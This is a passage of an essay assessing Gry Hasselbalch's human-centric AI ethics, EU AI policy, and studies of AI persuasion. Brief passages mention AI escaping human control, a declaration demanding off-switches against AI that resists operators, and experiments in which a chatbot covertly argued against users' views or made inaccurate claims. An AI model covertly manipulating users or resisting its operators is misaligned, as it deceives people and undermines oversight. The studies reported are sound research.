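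Hasselbalch's account is weakest in explaining what makes these values European. She mentions biased sentencing software in the United States and social credit scoring in China, but also European governments trying out predictive policing and even social scoring. Borsci and colleagues argue that the EU's plan ignored differences between its member states, which might each pursue a national strategy for AI. Hasselbalch can answer that culture is always contested, a view she takes from the cultural theorist Raymond Williams. But then "European values" describes one side of an unresolved argument among Europeans.

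### The missing red lines

Metzinger mainly complained about what the group had removed. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. As Klöver and Fanta report, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives pushed to delete the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

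Metzinger responded with a newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes at length. He accused industry of ethics washing and called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", though he also considered them the best in the world on the subject.

The charge is partly right. Industry had half the seats and the red lines disappeared, although the account of who removed them comes from people who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC particularly blamed the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. The expert group also interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, so work on ethics delayed work on regulation for some months. Metzinger says companies want ethics work to cause this kind of delay.

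Industry was not responsible for every cut. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) writes that he worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the final guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in, and only a footnote survived.

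In its policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, the group also returned to some of the deleted subjects and proposed new laws where risks were high. Hasselbalch gives mass citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as examples. She adds that the Commission, which had around 700 active expert groups, rarely devoted a whole communication to one group's advice, but did so for the guidelines. By the end of 2019 the Commission's new president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised legislation on AI in her first 100 days.

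The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 instead of a law. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and fellow group member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had not consulted the group, whose members read about the paper in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They liked the proposal to check AI systems before sale but objected to limiting these checks to high-risk sectors, since harmful uses can appear in any sector. They also regretted that the Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics.

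Hasselbalch was also disappointed, but her objection was that the Commission had reduced the values to legal compliance. She wanted investment in research, education and "ethical technology" alongside the rules. Metzinger had been asking for binding rules since 2019. His demand was more urgent, because a manager with no legal duty to listen can overrule even an engineer with excellent training in ethics. Hasselbalch's demand becomes more important once a law exists and companies need people who can apply it well.

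### Ethics as market policy

Metzinger suspected that the talk of ethics was decoration for an investment strategy. Krarup and Horst (2023) offer a less cynical explanation in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*. They analysed about 1,500 official EU documents mentioning AI from 1977 to 2021, and read 27 of the later ones closely. They found that the single market, the EU's project of removing barriers to trade and competition between its members, was a driving force behind the new rules. Officials presented free competition and ethical AI as compatible, and often as helping each other.

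The EU's treaties give its institutions unusually broad powers to remove barriers to competition. If France and Poland regulate AI differently, a company has to adapt its product for each country. The Commission can therefore justify common rules as a way to preserve the single market, and those rules can also protect people's rights.

Hasselbalch reports the economic motives herself and presents culture as an additional interest, so Krarup and Horst do not refute her. In its December 2018 draft, the expert group openly hoped to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". Metzinger came to accept some of this reasoning. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that trustworthy technology could give Europe an advantage over the United States and China. Hasselbalch and Tranberg had made the same argument about companies in their 2016 book.

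Their findings do show how little the human-centric ranking had been tested. As long as officials assume that ethics helps the market, they never have to choose between the two, as they would if protecting people made European companies less competitive.

### Vague, or too human?

Borsci and colleagues consider the requirements too broad, because the group wrote them for every type of AI. They warn that developers may look for shortcuts through the checklist instead of testing their systems thoroughly. They also cite a survey of 1,215 people with a stake in AI, 95 percent of whom doubted that trustworthiness could be ensured. The requirements are probably broad because 52 members with very different interests had to agree on them, and later laws and technical standards can add the details. But developers can't use the requirements to decide when a system is safe enough to release, and Borsci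 and colleagues found that reliable methods for this were still lacking.

A more philosophical objection is that a human-centric approach is anthropocentric, placing human beings above the rest of nature. Hasselbalch replies that the term refers to human responsibility for life in general and does not give human beings priority as a species. On this reading, human beings are at the centre because only they can be held responsible for what AI does. For example, a company that builds a data centre can be held responsible for the river water the centre uses.

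The guidelines support her up to a point, since developers are supposed to consider other living beings and future generations. But both the passage on moral primacy and her own ranking are about whose interests count most. If a data centre for a medical service would drain a wetland, human responsibility is a reason to take the wetland seriously, but human primacy is a reason to put the patients' interests first. Her reply explains well who must act, but it doesn't remove the priority for human interests that the critics object to.

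### What became of the guidelines

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Lawmakers cited the guidelines' seven requirements in its non-binding preamble and turned several of them into legal duties. Companies that provide high-risk systems, including systems that help decide who gets public benefits, have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. But lawmakers left environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes.

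Three of Metzinger's four red lines returned in some form in the AI Act, which bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. The Act does not cover military AI. The return of these three red lines is the best evidence against the view that the ethics debate was only a way to avoid regulation, although it took five years and the rules on facial recognition have exceptions.

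In 2024 Hasselbalch and Carolina Aguerre published a paper that presented the EU's human-centric approach as a source of "foundational elements for a global framework". A year later she described outside influence on the EU. In DataEthics' *An EU Digital Infrastructure Narrative*, written a week before Denmark took over the EU presidency in mid-2025, she notes that the Act faced challenges within months of its adoption. More than 1,000 stakeholders were contributing to a code of practice for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Campaign groups reported heavy pressure from American technology companies, and the US government's delegation had contacted the Commission and several member states to oppose the code as it stood.

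She concludes that European interests have never been the only influence on the EU's digital infrastructure. Security and alliances matter too. She recalls moderating a 2022 panel on European military capabilities and AI, which NATO's deputy secretary general opened. This conclusion corrects the emphasis of *Culture by design*, which treated infrastructure mainly as a place to put European values. A government that depends on the United States for its defence may find it hard to refuse American requests about software.

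In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed to delay part of the Act, in a package known as the digital omnibus. The duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026, could be postponed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards before they could comply, and those standards were late. That argument is reasonable, but the delay would leave people like the claimants in Hasselbalch's example relying for longer on data protection law and national rules to challenge a score.

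## Human power and the limits of machines

Hasselbalch wants people to keep power over AI partly because she thinks they can do something machines can't. She takes this idea from Henri Bergson, the French philosopher whom her Paris scene seems to describe. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Bergson argued that the intellect developed to help living beings act on things, so it works best when it can divide the world into separate, fixed pieces. He compared the intellect to film, in which a projector runs still pictures together but none of the pictures contains the movement. Bergson thought life was continuous change, which the intellect could measure but never grasp. He believed people know this change through intuition, a direct awareness from the inside, as when they feel time pass.

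A welfare file resembles the film strip. It records each month's wages and rent, and a caseworker can calculate correctly from every entry without noticing that the claimant's life is falling apart. Hasselbalch discussed Bergson's distinction between intellect and intuition on the podcast The Only Constant in March 2026. According to the episode's summary, AI captures intellect brilliantly but is "fundamentally incapable" of intuition.

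Bergson's point is more convincing when applied to records than to machines. There is no agreed test for intuition, so it's hard to see what evidence could show whether a machine has it. People who have intuition also often misjudge each other.

### Keeping the difficult decisions

In her doctorate, Hasselbalch argued that people adopt AI partly to escape difficult decisions. They face such decisions in hospitals, courts and wars, and often realise, or hear from others, that they have decided badly. She thinks the discomfort this causes is a reason to keep deciding. People who know they were wrong can criticise themselves and decide differently. Hasselbalch calls this capacity critical agency and says data processes lack it. She told DataEthics.eu that her greatest fear is that people will lose it, because democratic institutions depend on it.

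A welfare caseworker who suspends a payment because of a risk score has less reason to ask whether the suspension is right. After ten years, the office may have nobody left who can judge a case without the score.

But a prejudiced caseworker's capacity for self-criticism doesn't help a claimant if the caseworker never uses it. If software makes fewer mistakes, insisting on human judgment costs claimants money. Hasselbalch's argument is stronger where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. One of her examples is software that helps decide who gets a kidney. A program may be better than a doctor at predicting how long the kidney will last, but people need to be able to debate and revisit whether to favour the younger patient or the one who has waited longest.

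In the Taylor & Francis interview *Inspiring women in AI*, Hasselbalch advises using AI "for tasks where you don't lose your own power". In her example, someone who is bad at maths might let a chatbot help with a budget but should write their own articles, because people who hand over all their writing lose practice. The right tasks to hand over will differ from person to person, and an accountant might reasonably do the reverse.

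### Love as a kind of power

Hasselbalch has suggested that love could work as a new kind of power. Stanusch, in *Unlimited love can serve as a weapon against the liquidity of power*, reports a discussion of her 2021 book at John Cabot University that December. Hasselbalch cited the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who saw modern power as "liquid", meaning that it moves easily and is hard to pin down. She said that love could work as power because it is also liquid, and unconditional. She again drew on Bergson, who in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932) contrasted the morality of a closed group, which can coexist with hatred of outsiders, with an open morality that grows from love of all humanity.

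The data in the Paris register sorted people into those who belonged and those who didn't, but unconditional love doesn't depend on which list a person is on.

The two discussants welcomed the approach. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar, contrasted it with a "tech approach" that recognises no deep difference between people and machines and so allows people to be reduced to machines. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the EU expert group, preferred the word "human" to "human-centric" because she took the book to be about acting humanely rather than putting humans first. Neither explained how an official would apply love. Hasselbalch recalls in *Inspiring women in AI* that an American commissioner once asked her how to translate love and compassion into politics, but the anecdote ends without an answer. Lawmakers moved by love might give claimants the benefit of the doubt, but they would still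 need another way to decide how many false accusations are acceptable in return for catching one fraud.

### The seven traits

In *Human Power* (2025), Hasselbalch extends these ideas to seven traits that she says set humans apart from machines: creativity, intuition, emotion, life, defiance, love and compassion, and wisdom. She objects to a public debate that treats people as outdated software in need of a technological fix. She draws much of her material from literature, film, music, and interviews with artists and policymakers.

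Hasselbalch's idea of intuition in *Human Power* is close to Bergson's, and her discussion of love and compassion continues the argument of her 2021 book. In her endorsement of *Human Power*, Helle Porsdam, a historian at the University of Copenhagen, lists some of its other questions, such as whether AI can feel the environment, understand culture, empathise with others or feel injustice, and whether it could ever rebel. On this account, emotion and life have to do with being a creature to whom things matter. Hasselbalch's remarks about writing suggest that creativity is a practice as well as a product, since people can lose it by letting something else do the work for them. Wisdom seems closest to critical agency, because it grows when people live with the consequences of their bad decisions.

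Defiance has the clearest political use. A clerk in Paris in 1940 could have deliberately lost a card or warned the philosopher to stay at home. Chatbots refuse some requests, but only because companies trained them to, and a persecuting government could train one that didn't. Few people would want a machine that defied its operators whenever it disagreed with them. The case for protecting human defiance therefore doesn't depend on whether a machine could be defiant.

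Hasselbalch wants a politics that protects and strengthens these traits. Her most concrete worry in *Inspiring women in AI* is that companies build language models for profit and mainly support the most widely spoken languages, so speakers of smaller ones may be left behind. She puts more faith in projects by minority communities, and in AI for health and sustainable development, than in the products of the global AI race. A government could respond by paying for a model in a language that no company finds profitable, but it is less clear how it could protect wisdom.

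### Results and responsibility

The seven traits could support the claim that machines can't produce the results that people achieve through creativity or compassion. They could also support a quite different claim, that producing such results differs from experiencing something and being accountable for it.

The first claim no longer holds for creativity, at least in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. If a mathematician had found the proof, colleagues would have called it creative. A critic who says the model only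 recombined existing ideas needs a definition of creativity that includes human proofs but excludes this one.

Compassion is in a similar position, if judged by how it comes across. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charity donation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. They rated the AI as more empathetic.

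None of this affects the second claim. OpenAI's model had no career to lose if the proof was wrong, while the mathematicians who checked it put their reputations behind it. Whether an AI experiences anything is a separate, disputed question that a correct proof does little to settle. Responsibility is easier to establish. A claimant can demand reasons from a caseworker, and a court can order the office to pay compensation, but there is no obvious way to make a model bear the consequences of its mistake. This is a good argument for having a person answer for each important decision, but it doesn't show that the person has to do all the work. Most patients would presumably accept a more accurate diagnosis from software if a doctor took responsibility for it.

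Hasselbalch's language allows both readings. The first part of *Human Power* is called "What Machines Don't Have", which could refer to abilities or to experience. In *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence*, though, she cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running a program is never sufficient for thinking. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. The man's answers can be perfect, so the argument is about understanding rather than ability. Hasselbalch's warning about lost skills even assumes that machines have the relevant abilities, because nobody would stop writing if chatbots wrote unusable prose. Her work is more fairly read as claiming that machines lack experience, and her politics depends only on that claim.

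### AI beyond human control

Hasselbalch's 2021 article is about the machine learning that companies and states already use, not the attempt to build machines with human-level intelligence. She describes this machine learning as data processing with different degrees of autonomy. People define the problem, collect and clean the data, and train the model. She cites the legal scholars David Lehr and Paul Ohm, who say the resulting algorithms are the product of "intense human labor," not magical black boxes.

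Hasselbalch distrusts the image of an AI that escapes human control. Following the researchers Madeleine Clare Elish and danah boyd, she argues that the "magic" surrounding AI disempowers people by making them think they can do little about it. She adds that people can exploit the idea of autonomous AI for their own interests. For example, a welfare office might blame "the algorithm" for a suspended payment when a manager chose the threshold for suspending it, and a company might want investors to believe its product is almost too powerful to control.

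An analysis of interests can explain who benefits from the idea that people couldn't stop a very capable AI, but not whether the idea is true. Arms manufacturers profit from the fear of invasion, for example, but invasions do happen. Whether people could stop such an AI depends on how it behaves and what safeguards they have built, and an analysis of interests can't measure either. Leaving this question out was reasonable in an article about hiring and sentencing software, but it is harder to justify now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

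In *Inspiring women in AI*, the dangers Hasselbalch describes come mostly from people. She worries about autonomous weapons because people at war set aside norms they usually follow, including the norm against killing. She saw something similar in the pandemic, when institutions rushed to adopt flawed systems for deciding who would get a respirator. The interview doesn't cover human extinction, a pause in AI development or technical safety research, so it doesn't show where she stands on them.

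### The sovereignty of the mind

On 12 February 2026, at an AI festival in Cannes, Hasselbalch signed the International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026). DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* (2026) lists among her fellow signatories Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Signing alongside Uuk doesn't commit her to the institute's other positions. The declaration disowns any "futile attempt to stop innovation".

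The signatories want the right to freedom of thought in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include protection against manipulation on an industrial scale. They worry about chatbots that people treat as companions, because the owner of such a system could use what it learns about users' fears to shape their beliefs. They call this business "capitalism of minds".

The signatories want clear limits on AI that simulates intimacy. Providers would have to warn users about dependency and make it easy to leave, and they could not make addiction a design goal. AI in political communication, education, employment and essential services would face closer scrutiny. The signatories also ask for international red lines, education that preserves critical thinking, and open-source European models that nobody may use for manipulative companions. That last condition would be difficult to enforce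 because anyone can download an open model, including people who would ignore the condition.

Hasselbalch's vocabulary appears in the text, which mentions "human power" and says that human qualities "cannot be represented or replicated in data". The signatories would have done better without the second phrase, since a chatbot that makes a lonely person dependent on it is dangerous because it replicates affection well enough to do so.

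Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that commercial media and advertising had manipulated thought on a large scale long before AI. Manipulative chatbots can still be harmful, but the objection exposes a problem with the scope of the signatories' proposal. They want a firm boundary against systems "designed or used to manipulate thought at scale", and many advertising campaigns would cross it. They could reply that chatbots, unlike billboards, take in people's secrets and respond to them. That would justify special rules for companion chatbots, but not such a general boundary.

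*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared a month later, with signatories ranging from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. It raises the same concern about addictive and manipulative chatbots, and Hasselbalch could have made its demand that AI should "empower, rather than enfeeble" users. But it goes much further on control, calling for off-switches and for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. It also rejects legal personhood for AI and calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The Cannes text is mainly about what AI companies do to people's minds and makes no comparable demand about AI that resists its operators.

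### How well AI persuades

The Cannes signatories describe AI as a technology of "hyper-persuasion", or worse, one that appeals exclusively to emotional vulnerabilities and bypasses reflection. The best evidence on hyper-persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

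| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

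AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version.

These systems persuaded people by supplying information, which fits badly with the idea that AI persuades only through emotional weakness. But the researchers had told them to do this, so the result is weak evidence about companion chatbots that flatter their users. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments fall between the two, because participants got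 reasons, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, and nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. The Cannes demands don't address accuracy directly, although it may matter more here than simulated intimacy.

Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

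The fear of constant, hidden influence gets less support. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

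One point could still decide a close election if a company did this to millions of voters. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may discuss economics with a chatbot much less often than their loneliness. But it tests the Cannes signatories' fear of covert political influence more closely than anything Hackenburg and colleagues did, and the effect was very small. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world.

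These results are also relevant to Downes's comparison. Tadepalli cites research in which conversations with AI moved voters several times more than typical political advertisements do. But people have to choose to argue with a chatbot, whereas they see advertisements without asking to.

The experiments give more support to the signatories' worry about a "handful of gatekeepers". Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. This is close to Hasselbalch's original concern with the power of large platforms. A company could tilt a debate without manipulating anyone, by having its model produce a good case for only one side.
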